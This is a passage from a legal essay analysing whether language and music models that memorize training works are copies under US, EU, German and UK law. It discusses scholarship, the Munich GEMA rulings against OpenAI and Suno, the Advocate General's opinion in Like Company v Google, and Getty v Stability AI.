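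Section 101 allows for help from a machine but doesn't mention help from a person who already owns the book. How much this matters depends on what the person has to supply. Researchers could extract most of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B in short pieces with 800-token prompts. If someone could enter the first 800 tokens once and get the rest of the novel, they would have supplied less than 1% of it, and the model would be a copy on either test. If every new piece of 50 tokens requires another 800 from the printed book, the model is useless to anyone who doesn't have the book, and it is at most a copy of some excerpts. The coverage figure for *Beloved* doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the researchers took every prompt from the real text.

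Excerpts can still infringe if they contain more than a trivial amount of protected expression. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, and courts set no fixed minimum length. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention one court that found infringement in the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug, and another that refused to protect the phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

Sometimes the user supplies none of the text that the model reproduces. Google DeepMind researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word, such as "book", forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of which matched web pages, including a nearly exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black. They recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200. But they couldn't choose which text they got, so it is unclear whether a court applying Lemley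 and Cooper's test would call the biography easy to extract.

### Copies that nobody reads

The copyright scholar Oren Bracha objects to the whole approach. In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production* (2024), he argues that copyright protects expression and that training only extracts "meta-information" about it, such as how sentences and stories work. He considers the copying done during training to be "physical reproduction, delinked from enjoyment of the expressive value of a work" (quoted in Cooper and Grimmelmann), and so outside copyright altogether. On this view, expression reappears only in the outputs. Haviv and colleagues place Bracha among several scholars who hold that purely technical copying doesn't use a work "as a work".

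Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that if a model reproduces a novel, its weights can't contain only meta-information, because the output includes the novel's own sentences. This refutes Bracha's description of what is in the weights, at least for memorized works, but not the underlying principle. One could accept that the sentences are in the weights and still argue that nobody enjoys them until the model produces them.

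Lemley and Cooper sympathise with Bracha's principle as policy but doubt that it is the law. Courts have repeatedly refused to require that a copy communicate anything to anyone, and they protect unpublished letters. The statute also covers objects from which a work can be "reproduced", as an alternative to "perceived" or "communicated". The player-piano case also weighs against the principle, because the Supreme Court's 1908 rule resembled Bracha's and Congress displaced it. The precedent is imperfect, though, because people made piano rolls so that audiences could hear the music, whereas a developer usually doesn't want its model to recite anything.

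Bracha also makes a narrower argument, based on the doctrine of merger. Nobody can own an idea, so copyright doesn't protect expression that people can't avoid using when they use the idea. Similarly, if a model must memorize some expression to learn unprotected patterns, that much memorization should be lawful. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this the stronger argument, though courts would have to stretch the doctrine, which normally limits what a plaintiff can own rather than excusing what a defendant did. The argument also depends on how much memorization is necessary, and researchers disagree about that. Haviv and colleagues cite theoretical results in which a model can't learn a task without retaining some information about particular examples, but these results don't show which information, or whether it is expression. Models of similar size differ so widely in how much of *The Alchemist*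 they memorized that it is hard to believe a capable model needs to memorize the book.

### An answer its authors dislike

Lemley and Cooper offer their test as a prediction of what courts will do, and they call the result unsatisfying. Under the test, a model's lawfulness depends on text that may never reach a reader. The test also burdens open-weight developers most. A closed-weight developer makes relatively few copies of its model, while each download of an open-weight model creates another copy of every work in it. Lemley and Cooper see no reason to think open models are more harmful merely because of how they are distributed.

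Developers would also struggle to comply. Testing about 0.1% of the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of computing time on graphics chips, and Books3 is a small part of what those models trained on. A developer can't license the works its model has memorized without knowing which they are. Removing a work from a finished model is difficult and perhaps impossible, and trying to can damage the model in other ways.

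Lemley and Cooper would ideally restrict copyright to copies that reach people, by striking the word "reproduced" from the Copyright Act's definition of "copies." That might not be enough, because the definition would still cover anything from which a work "can be perceived" with a machine, and a person who runs Llama can perceive *Harry Potter* on the screen. Congress would have to change the word "can" as well. Lemley and Cooper also fear that if Congress reopened the Act, industry lobbying might make it worse.

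Courts could get part of the way without Congress. Two appeals courts have held that data a computer buffers for a few seconds isn't fixed, and a judge might extend the idea to text that exists in a model only to help it write other things, although weights last for years. A judge might also call a memorized work trivial if users can't practically get it out, just as courts have excused films that show a picture briefly and out of focus in the background. That would help a chatbot with good filters more than an open model. But such defences usually fail, according to a study that Lemley and Cooper cite.

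Fair use is the more familiar argument. Two California judges held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, and the same reasoning might cover text that stays in the weights and only influences new writing. Cooper and Grimmelmann would rather courts excuse a model as fair use than hold that it isn't a copy, because fair use lets a judge consider how often the model reproduces protected text and what its developer did to prevent that. But a model, unlike a training dataset, is usually a commercial product, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

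### The Copyright Office and the courts

The US Copyright Office supports the statutory argument. According to Lemley and Cooper, its 2025 report on generative AI training declared that weights are fixed in a tangible medium and that anything contained in them is therefore a fixed copy, but cited no case for this. The inference is reasonable, since weights on a drive are at least as stable as a film on a drive, but it settles only fixation. Lemley and Cooper disagree with Cooper and Grimmelmann about whether a novel that appears once in a thousand tries is "contained" in the weights, and the Office's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

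When Lemley and Cooper completed their article, no US court had squarely decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. They last checked the case trackers they cite at the end of August 2026. The California rulings concerned copies that developers made for training, which the defendants admitted making and defended as fair use. The *Times* has raised the question more directly in court by alleging that the weights of OpenAI's models encode retrievable copies of its articles. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, but that claim doesn't depend on whether a particular work can be extracted. The Munich court has accepted a version of the argument that a model is a copy of works it has memorized.

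### Models A and B again

Model A, which reproduces a whole novel when given its opening, is a copy on both tests. If the model is locked in a safe, anyone with the key and a large enough computer can still read the novel, and the developer has the key. The developer might argue that the locked copy is harmless because nobody can read it. A federal appeals court once remarked, in a case about a video-sharing site, that storing material no one could access might well not infringe, but the developer can access this novel.

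If Model B, which learned from pirated books and recites none of them, also retains none of their text, it is not a copy on either test. The third premise is then false for this model, and the comparison with a video recorder is fair. Real models are seldom such clear cases. Lemley and Cooper say that Llama 3.1 70B contains no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods show. Yet in the tests on books, 0.38% of the novel fell in passages that the model would complete at least once in a hundred tries, or about 380 words in a 100,000-word book. If those words are the copyright notice and a few quotations from other people, which models often memorize, Kadrey has no claim to them. If they are Kadrey's own prose, Llama may be a copy of a very small part of the novel, and a court would have to decide whether that part is too small to matter.

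## German and EU rulings on works stored in a model

The Munich Regional Court I in Germany has twice ruled that a model is a copy of the works it has memorized, a question American courts had left open. The first ruling, in November 2025, was about song lyrics, and the second, in July 2026, was about melodies. GEMA, the German society that licenses songwriters' work and collects their royalties, brought both cases.

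The argument is easier to make in EU law than under the American statute. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. The directive has no definition of a copy for lawyers to dispute. EU law also has no general fair use defence, so a developer that has reproduced a work needs the owner's permission or a specific exception. AI companies usually rely on the exception for text and data mining.

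### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

The court decided *GEMA v OpenAI* (case 42 O 14139/24) on 11 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the case concerned lyrics by nine German authors, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a widely known hit in Germany. GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT had supplied the words of a named song when someone asked for them.

OpenAI replied that its models do not store specific texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users were responsible for the outputs, because the models produce them only when a user enters a prompt.

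The judges compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics. The lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by chance, and the prompts were too simple to have supplied them. Researchers use control tests to rule out both chance and the prompt as explanations. The court ran no such tests, but it needed them less than a researcher does with a 50-token passage, because a prompt that gives only a song's title contains hardly any of its words.

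The court then held that the lyrics were reproducibly fixed in the models' parameters. It didn't matter that they were stored only as probability values, because Article 2 covers reproduction in any form and it is enough that people can perceive the work with technical help. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the theory that a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. Cooper and Grimmelmann read the American definition in much the same way. In the photo agency Getty's case against Stability AI, a London court had just taken a different view of weights under a UK statute. Herzog (2025), an Israeli law firm, presents the two rulings as opposites.

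The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, while the users had only asked simple questions. Okoń (2025), in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, explains that the outputs infringed copyright both as reproductions and as communication to the public.

GEMA won an injunction, an order for information about OpenAI's use of the lyrics, and a finding that OpenAI owed damages. The court rejected only the claim that attributing ChatGPT's occasional garbled versions of the lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. The judgment was open to appeal.

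### From lyrics to music

On 31 July 2026 the same chamber decided *GEMA v Suno* (case 42 O 763/25). Suno is an American company whose program turns a short text prompt into a finished song. The case concerned six compositions, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and, again, "Atemlos durch die Nacht". This time GEMA claimed rights only in the music, not the lyrics. Conventus Law, a legal news site, describes the judgment in detail.

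Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings, which it took from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction called the Rolling Cipher. It bundled each recording with its title, genre and lyrics, and converted the sound into tokens. Rounding during the conversion discards fine detail, so the finished model doesn't contain the recordings. GEMA argued that the model still contains the compositions.

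That required a looser test. In the OpenAI case the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", which doesn't describe music that a program has rounded off. The court now held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters take over at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns a model normally learns. The test depends on what the model has kept, not how much. This is broader than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion. Some loosening was probably unavoidable with music, since two performances of the same tune can differ in every detail of sound. But the looser test makes it harder to distinguish memorizing a song from learning a style.

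To gather evidence, GEMA prompted Suno's program with the lyrics, a style tag and the title of each song, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno objected that the lyrics had steered the program towards the original tune. The court answered that lyrics do constrain a melody, because a stressed syllable has to fall on a stressed beat, but that the same words could be set to entirely different music. If the original melody came out, it must therefore have come from the model. This is a fairly good answer to Haviv and colleagues' complaint that people who extract a work often supply much of it themselves. GEMA did supply the words, which identified the song it wanted, but they didn't contain the tune.

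Suno's better objection was to the number of attempts. GEMA entered 338 prompts and repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times before it got a match. The court held that repetition doesn't steer a model, because the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but each repetition is another chance for an accidental match. If the probability of one were one in a thousand per attempt, the chance of at least one in 176 attempts would be about 16%. An accidental match to a whole melody is surely much less likely, but coincidence is harder to rule out for a short refrain such as the one from "Mambo No. 5", one of the six works.

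The court held that a single matching output per work was enough. It refused to appoint an expert on memorization, largely on procedural grounds, because Suno had neither addressed the research GEMA submitted on the subject nor offered another explanation for the matches. An expert could have tested the program on lyrics by the same songwriters that were set to music only after its training, and measured how often it produced the real tune. A later defendant that runs such a test itself might have more success, since the refusal depended on how Suno had argued its case.

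The court also compared the outputs with the originals without expert help. It treated the question as one for an average listener, though the judges went through the works note by note.

Suno argued that its model's parameters couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. The court was rightly not persuaded, because GEMA's claim covered only six songs, all of them popular.

The court compared the model's form of storage to JPEG and MP3 files. A progressively stored JPEG scatters the information about a picture through the file, and an MP3 leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Suno argued that a reproduction needs a stable state of storage that someone can locate and read out repeatedly, whatever the context. The court thought a model met that condition for anyone with full access to its parameters, and added that the law doesn't require repeatable playback. The court's first point makes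 technical sense, because someone who holds the weights can fix the random choices and get the same song every time, even though a user of Suno's website may need 176 attempts.

The court prohibited Suno from reproducing the works in the model in Germany. It also found infringement in training the model, in offering it to the public and in its outputs. For four of the six works, Suno must also tell GEMA how much it used them and pay damages. Suno can appeal.

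Because the training took place in the United States, the court applied American law to it and rejected the fair use defense. It did not decide whether the weights are also copies under American law. The finding about the model therefore rests on German law and on the model being on servers in Germany. (Suno denied that it was, but too late for the court to consider the denial.) By the same reasoning, anyone who downloads an open-weight model that has memorized a song onto a computer in Germany makes a copy of the song there.

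### Why the mining exception failed

The Munich court accepts that the text and data mining exception applies to AI training. In its view, analysis itself doesn't concern copyright, and the exception permits the copying that analysis requires, such as converting files and making back-ups while assembling the training data.

The court considered a memorized work different because the developer has taken the work itself as well as information about it. The exception is based on the assumption that analysis does not affect the author's market, and the court thought this no longer holds once the work is in the parameters. It also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would get no payment and because the developer created the risk of memorization.

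The directive doesn't settle the point. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Memorisation in generative models and EU copyright law* (2024) noted, well before either ruling, that the legislature seems to have assumed that copies would be made while preparing the data and would not be present in the model. This could mean that it never meant to permit copies in models, or merely that it never thought about them. The rules on retention somewhat support the Munich court. Developers may keep copies only for as long as mining requires, and a song that stays in the weights for as long as the company sells the product is hard to fit within that limit.

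In the Suno case, the court went further and said that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Every large model that researchers have tested has memorized something, so the remark could undo the court's own holding that the exception applies to training. One could reconcile the two by applying the exception to each work separately. Assuming Meta had lawful access to the books, which pirated e-books don't give, the exception would then cover its training on *Sandman Slim*, if Llama has memorized none of it, but not its training on *Harry Potter*. However, a developer would find out only after training whether it had needed a licence.

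Suno would have lost on this exception even without the point about memorization. The exception requires lawful access, and the court held that Suno had none, since YouTube let people listen to the songs but used the Rolling Cipher to block downloads. Suno also argued that it complied with the EU AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The court replied that this duty exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights, and that meeting it doesn't replace a licence.

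### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the directives mean for all member states. Its first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the dispute began. A Hungarian news site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary, it added a pool, with exact dimensions, that the article did not mention. The site's owner, Like Company, sued. It relies on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and claims no copyright in the articles.

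A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that the Court reject both training questions as inadmissible. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication in any case.

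For completeness, the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that training a language model on protected works involves acts of reproduction, and that the mining exception generally permits them. In his view, the "three-step test" doesn't require a narrower reading of the exception. That test confines exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder.

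KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) sets out two limits on this permission. Developers must have lawful access, so they can't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or bypass technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, such as those in a website's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may collect. Szpunar and the Munich court agree on lawful access, and Suno's downloads would fail that requirement under either approach.

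The Court's press release doesn't show how Szpunar treats works memorized in a model. His discussion of reproduction has a separate part headed "The trained model in itself", after the part on training and the stages before it, but the press release reports only his general view that training is permitted "as a rule". The Munich court could accept that view without changing either of its rulings, since it also allows training and objects to what remains in the parameters afterwards. Weights need an exception only if they are a reproduction, and in that case someone still has to decide whether the exception covers them. Szpunar's general view is harder to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that unavoidable memorization takes training outside the exception altogether, because the exception would then almost never apply.

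Google's response to the opinion shows how easily the two questions can be confused. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who welcomed the passage on training and added that Gemini learns in order to produce original content rather than reproduce existing works. That may well be the aim, but OpenAI and Suno presumably shared it, and their models still reproduced songs.

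Szpunar warns that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, though they usually follow such opinions. The judgment, which AFP expects in about six months, may not address weights. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), some scholars had reasonable grounds for treating a model as a copy, but the Court could probably leave the question aside. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, complained that the facts of the case were unclear and that the questions mixed up training with the use of a chatbot.

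The rest of the opinion is about Gemini's answers. It has less to do with weights because Gemini fetches current articles from the web when a user asks about the news, so an answer can contain text from the publisher's site even if the model has memorized none of it.

### What European critics object to

According to Okoń, most German and international scholars agree with the Munich court that memorization is reproduction. He cites Leistner and Antoine for the minority view that memorization falls outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. One reply is the comparison in *GEMA v Suno* with a JPEG, whose information is scattered through the file. This is only partly satisfying, because a program can find every part of a JPEG, but nobody can yet list the weights that hold "Daddy Cool". But Article 2 doesn't say that a reproduction's exact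 location must be known. If a model plays the tune when given only the lyrics, the work has been identified well enough for most purposes.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, accuses the court of stretching "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. It objects that the court found infringement in the mere possibility of reconstructing a work, without any physical copy in the model. But the weights are physically stored on a server, and the objection assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether they count as a copy of the lyrics. The post is more convincing when it argues that the ruling undermines the mining exception, a criticism that Okoń shares. In November 2025 one could still reply that only memorized works were affected, but the court's later remark about unavoidable memorization makes that reply much weaker.

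Some critics would use a different exception, for the incidental inclusion of a work in other material. It typically protects a film-maker whose scene happens to show a painting on a wall. Okoń examines whether it could apply to memorization. The comparison has some appeal, because developers rarely want a model to reproduce the works it was trained on, and a song is a tiny part of what a model learned. The Munich court rejected the defence in OpenAI's case. ChatGPT's users could get the song on its own by asking for it, which a film's viewers can't do with a painting in the background.

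Andres Guadamuz, who teaches law at the University of Sussex, is sceptical of this argument. Google funded Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study of the Like Company case. In TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, he recalls that claimants first alleged that models were databases full of infringing copies, and that when judges soon dismissed this, they argued that models at least act like storage devices because they can memorize some works. He is right that the claim has changed, but the new version is narrower and better supported. GEMA named six works and produced a match for each, and it never alleged that Suno's model holds millions of recordings.

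Guadamuz has also argued that courts should analyse training and outputs separately, and he criticised some of Szpunar's questions at the hearing for this reason in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar ultimately did keep the two separate. A memorized work is hard to fit into this division because it enters the model during training but is usually discovered only when it appears in an output.

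Okoń also argues that the usual remedies don't fit, because nobody can selectively remove a memorized work from a model. He thinks the ruling favours closed models over open ones and may discourage companies from building AI infrastructure in Europe. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* also warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share of the revenue.

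The Munich court showed little sympathy for arguments of this kind. It said that neither EU nor German law recognizes a business model that takes other people's intellectual property free of charge. That reasoning is a good answer to a developer who wants its model to recite songs without paying for them, but a weaker one to a developer who tried to prevent memorization and failed.

### A model that memorizes but never recites

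ChatGPT and Suno both produced the songs at issue in the Munich cases, so neither case involved a product with a filter that blocks every output resembling a song the model has memorized. But the court treated the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs as separate infringements, so we can work out which would remain if a company used such a filter.

A perfect filter would prevent infringing outputs, and the claim about offering access to the model would probably fail too. The court held that Suno communicated the songs to the public as soon as it gave people access to a model from which they could retrieve them, even if nobody did. Conventus Law reads the ruling as requiring both that the model has memorized the work and that the work appears in response to open-ended prompts, and a perfect filter would prevent the second.

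The filter would not defeat the claim about the model itself, because it sits outside the model and leaves the parameters unchanged. The court judged whether the storage was stable by what someone with full access to the parameters could do, and the developer has that access. On this reasoning, the developer infringes by keeping the weights on a German server, just as it would by keeping an unlicensed recording there without ever playing it.

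However, GEMA might never find out that a filtered model had memorized works. In both cases the evidence of memorization was the product's output, and a good filter would remove that evidence. GEMA would then have to persuade a court to order tests on the unfiltered model. It could test an open-weight model itself, so the rule would be easiest to enforce against the developers who are most open about their models.

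The company's best defence would be the mining exception. The Munich court refused to apply it partly because memorization affects the author's own market, but text that nobody can read seems unlikely to do that. The three-step test also looks easier to meet if no output competes with the song. But the court's main point was that the model had taken over the work rather than just analysed it, and a filter doesn't change that. The company would probably lose in Munich and need a different answer from the Court of Justice.

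Okoń proposes two ways to avoid this result. One is to limit liability to developers who reproduce works intentionally or fail to take reasonable safeguards, much as the Court of Justice already does for communication to the public. Szpunar takes a similar approach to chatbot answers and would hold a provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. If applied to weights, this rule would protect a company that runs its model behind a filter. It would do less for an open-weight developer, whose users can run the model without a filter, unless courts also counted precautions taken during training, such as removing duplicate texts. Okoń's other proposal is to exclude memorization from the reproduction right. That would treat open and closed models alike, and GEMA could sue over the songs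 a model produces but not over the weights.

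## Derivative works and infringing imports: models condemned by how they were made

GEMA could sue over songs because ChatGPT and Suno's program reproduced them. Most authors are in a weaker position. Like Richard Kadrey, they may be able to show that a developer trained a model on their books, but they can't get the model to reproduce them. To attack the model itself, they have to argue that it is unlawful because protected works were used to make it, even if nobody can extract any of those works.

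Lawyers often plead this claim alongside the claim that the model contains a copy, and the two are easily confused. If a developer could delete every memorized passage from a finished model without damaging it, the claim about copies would fail, but the claim about how the model was made would remain because the developer would still have made it from the same books. An author has to run the model to prove what it contains, but the developer's training records can prove what it was made from. The claim about how the model was made would also reach much further if it succeeded, because nearly everyone whose work was in the training data could bring it, and developers could not defeat it by removing duplicates or adding filters.

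### What a derivative work must borrow

American authors have usually made this argument by calling the model a derivative work, which in US law is a new work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. The statutory definition also covers any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts a work. A language model is clearly based on its training text in the ordinary sense of the words, so the argument has some appeal.

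Courts read the definition more narrowly. According to the congressional committee report on the 1976 Act, an infringing derivative work must incorporate part of the earlier work in some form, and a piece of music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), the author of a musical play about stranded aliens argued that the film *E.T.* was derived from it. The appeals court held that a work isn't derivative unless its maker substantially copied the earlier one.

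The authors' best precedent is probably *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), about files that added new levels to the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The files contained none of the game's artwork and only specified which of the game's own pictures to show and where. The court still found that they infringed, because they continued the game's story. A file of instructions can therefore be a derivative work without containing any of the original pictures. But anyone who played those levels would see Duke Nukem having further adventures, and an author can't point to anything comparable if a model's outputs don't resemble the author's book.

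A New York judge's 2008 decision on an unauthorised *Harry Potter* encyclopedia is a closer comparison. The judge held that it was not a derivative work, because it arranged facts about the novels for reference and didn't retell their story. The encyclopedia still infringed copyright, because it copied too much of J. K. Rowling's wording. What a model learns from a novel is a bit like the facts in that encyclopedia, and the passages it memorises are like the copied wording.

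### Andersen and Kadrey

Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI and two other companies in a California federal court over Stable Diffusion. They argued that the model contained compressed copies of its training pictures and that everything it generated was a derivative work of those pictures. But they admitted that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture.

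In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case but allowed the artists to amend it. He doubted that a derivative-work claim could succeed unless they alleged that the outputs were substantially similar to their pictures. He also told them to explain whether "compressed copies" meant that the model held the pictures themselves or mathematical instructions that could rebuild them. He let Andersen proceed with her claim that Stability had copied her pictures for training.

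The next month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected the claim that Meta's Llama models were themselves derivative works. The authors argued that the models couldn't function without expressive information extracted from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical", because he saw no way to understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books.

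That seems right for *Sandman Slim*. It is less obvious for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which a later Llama model can reproduce almost entirely, but an author who relies on this is again arguing about what the model contains rather than how it was made. Franceschelli and colleagues favoured the derivative-work label because a model's outputs usually differ from its training data. Under the courts' test, that difference counts against the claim.

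The artists in *Andersen* changed their argument in an amended complaint, which relied on research that had extracted training pictures from image generators and on the former Stability chief's boast about how far the company had compressed its training images. In August 2024 Orrick let their claims about the model proceed, holding that it might contain the works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" and that this change of medium was no obstacle at that stage. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so he did not find that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's pictures. The surviving claim was about what the model contains, so it doesn't help an artist whose work left no recoverable trace in it.

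### What Getty claimed in London

Section 27 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 looks much more like a rule about origin. Under it, an article is an "infringing copy" if "its making constituted an infringement". Section 27(3) extends this to imported articles whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK. It is secondary infringement to import an infringing copy, except for private and domestic use, or to possess or distribute one in the course of a business. The person must have known, or had reason to believe, that the article was an infringing copy.

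Getty Images, which licenses photographs, relied on this provision against Stability AI. It originally also alleged that Stability had copied its pictures in the UK to train Stable Diffusion and that some of the model's outputs infringed its copyright. By the end of the trial in June 2025 it had dropped both of these claims, the first because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and the second because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs.

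Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) decided the remaining claims in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. Getty won part of its trade mark claim because old versions of the model sometimes generated pictures with distorted Getty watermarks. The remaining copyright claim was about the model's weights rather than its outputs.

Getty argued that the weights became an infringing copy when people downloaded them in the UK, because of how they had been made. Training had involved downloading copies of the images to Amazon's servers and making temporary copies in the memory of graphics chips, while the program adjusted the weights in response to them. Doing this in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty did not claim that the weights were a copy of its photographs or stored any of them, and argued that it didn't need to. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can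 memorize training images, but there was no evidence that it had memorized any of the photographs in the case.

### Why a download can be an article

Stability first replied that an "article" has to be a physical object, and that no physical object enters the country when someone downloads a file. The judge disagreed. She thought the word had no fixed meaning and had to be read in the context of the rest of the Act, which says that copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". English courts also generally read old statutes in the light of new technology. If only physical objects counted, these provisions would not protect authors against people who trade in electronic copies online.

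Part of Smith's reasoning is technically wrong. She described cloud storage as having no physical form, but files in the cloud are stored on drives in a data centre. But her practical point about electronic trade doesn't depend on that description.

The meaning of "article" also matters less if a model contains someone's work. Downloading such a model in the UK would presumably copy the work there, which is ordinary infringement. Getty needed the import rule because it wasn't claiming that the model contained its photographs.

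### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), a case about a memory chip that stored an infringing copy of a work for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the chip was an infringing copy for as long as it contained the work. He also wrote that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and need not remain a copy afterwards. Getty argued that the same was true of the weights, because Stability copied the photographs while making the model.

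Smith pointed out that the chip had at least contained the work for a moment, whereas the weights never had. She held that an infringing copy has to be a copy at some point. Although the Act defines the phrase "infringing copy", she thought the word "copy" still contributes to its meaning. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". The temporary copies had been in the memory of the graphics chips, which people didn't download.

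Getty has the stronger argument if section 27 is read on its own, because the section defines an infringing copy by how the article was made and doesn't mention what it contains. But Getty's reading depends on the word "constituted". Making a pirated DVD constitutes an infringement, because producing the disc and copying the film are the same act. Training a model without permission to copy the works involves infringement, but it also produces something besides those copies. If involvement were enough, a car might be an infringing copy of a technical manual that its designers had photocopied.

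Getty could answer that the car's designers might have bought the manual, while nobody can train a model on a photograph without copying it into a computer's memory. That makes training a stronger case than the car, but it doesn't quite turn the weights into a copy. Parliament has also used clearer words when it wanted to condemn a product for how it was made. The Patents Act 1977 makes it an infringement to import a product obtained directly by a patented process. Copyright law has no such clause, unless section 27 counts as one.

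Getty also argued that section 27(3) should stop people from avoiding UK law by copying abroad and then importing the results. The judge replied that Parliament can't have meant the section to cover a model that isn't an infringing copy. This answer is weak because it assumes her own reading of "infringing copy", the phrase in dispute.

### What would follow if Getty won the legal point

The judge also made findings of fact in case an appeal court disagreed with her, and most of them favoured Getty. She found that people had downloaded Stable Diffusion onto UK computers many times, perhaps millions, and that these downloads counted as imports. She also found that Stability was responsible for distributing several versions through Hugging Face and knew enough about its training data to be liable. In February 2023 one employee had emailed that every model the company had in development was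 "not releasable", partly because of copyright.

Some people instead used the model through DreamStudio, Stability's online service, sending prompts to servers abroad and getting pictures back. They never received the weights, so the judge found that nothing had been imported, and Getty accepted this.

Getty also had to prove that it owned the photographs, and it failed to do so for two sample pictures because it couldn't show which company in its group had employed the photographer at the time. Anyone who brings an origin claim over millions of works may face the same problem for many of them.

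### The appeal

In December 2025, in a second judgment in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on the secondary infringement claim. She thought the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ, and that no court had previously considered it for an AI model. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims after pursuing them as far as closing submissions, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

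Oliver Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts that the question is purely legal, since the result also depended on complicated factual findings and Getty's concessions. He is right about the trial, but the concessions also let the appeal test the origin theory on its own, because the judges have to assume that none of Getty's photographs are in the weights.

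The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026, and the BPI, which represents the British record industry, intervened. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would ask the court to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. Popple and Acton, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected a decision within one or two months of the hearing. Until the court decides, the High Court's ruling stands.

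On appeal, Getty mostly repeats the textual arguments it lost on, and also complains that the judge looked only at the finished model and ignored its development. Popple and Acton think the case is arguable either way. They warn that a win for Getty could make an article infringing if anyone had used an infringing work at any stage of producing it. They also think the court could hold that an article must be a physical object after all. Stability would then win, but the court might never decide whether an imported drive containing the same weights is an infringing copy.

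### London and Munich

The London ruling and the one in *GEMA v OpenAI* a week later had opposite results, and Herzog presented them as opposites, but the courts were answering different questions. GEMA claimed that song lyrics were in the model and had outputs to prove it, whereas Getty accepted that its photographs were not in the weights and argued that this made no difference.

If Getty had sued in Munich, where the court asks whether the parameters have taken over at least part of a work's content, it would probably have lost its claim about the weights. GEMA would have had a good chance in London, because the UK Act covers storage in any medium and Smith accepted that even a momentary copy is enough.

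There may still be some disagreement about what it means to store a work. Smith wrote in general terms that the model doesn't store its training data, and she accepted expert evidence that a 3.44-gigabyte file can't hold a 220-terabyte dataset. The Munich court rejected a similar argument from Suno. The London evidence doesn't contradict that ruling, since the expert said only that the weights could not hold all the images. Popple and Acton expect the Getty appeal to leave open whether a model stores works, so that question will have to wait for another UK case.

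### What a ruling on training settles

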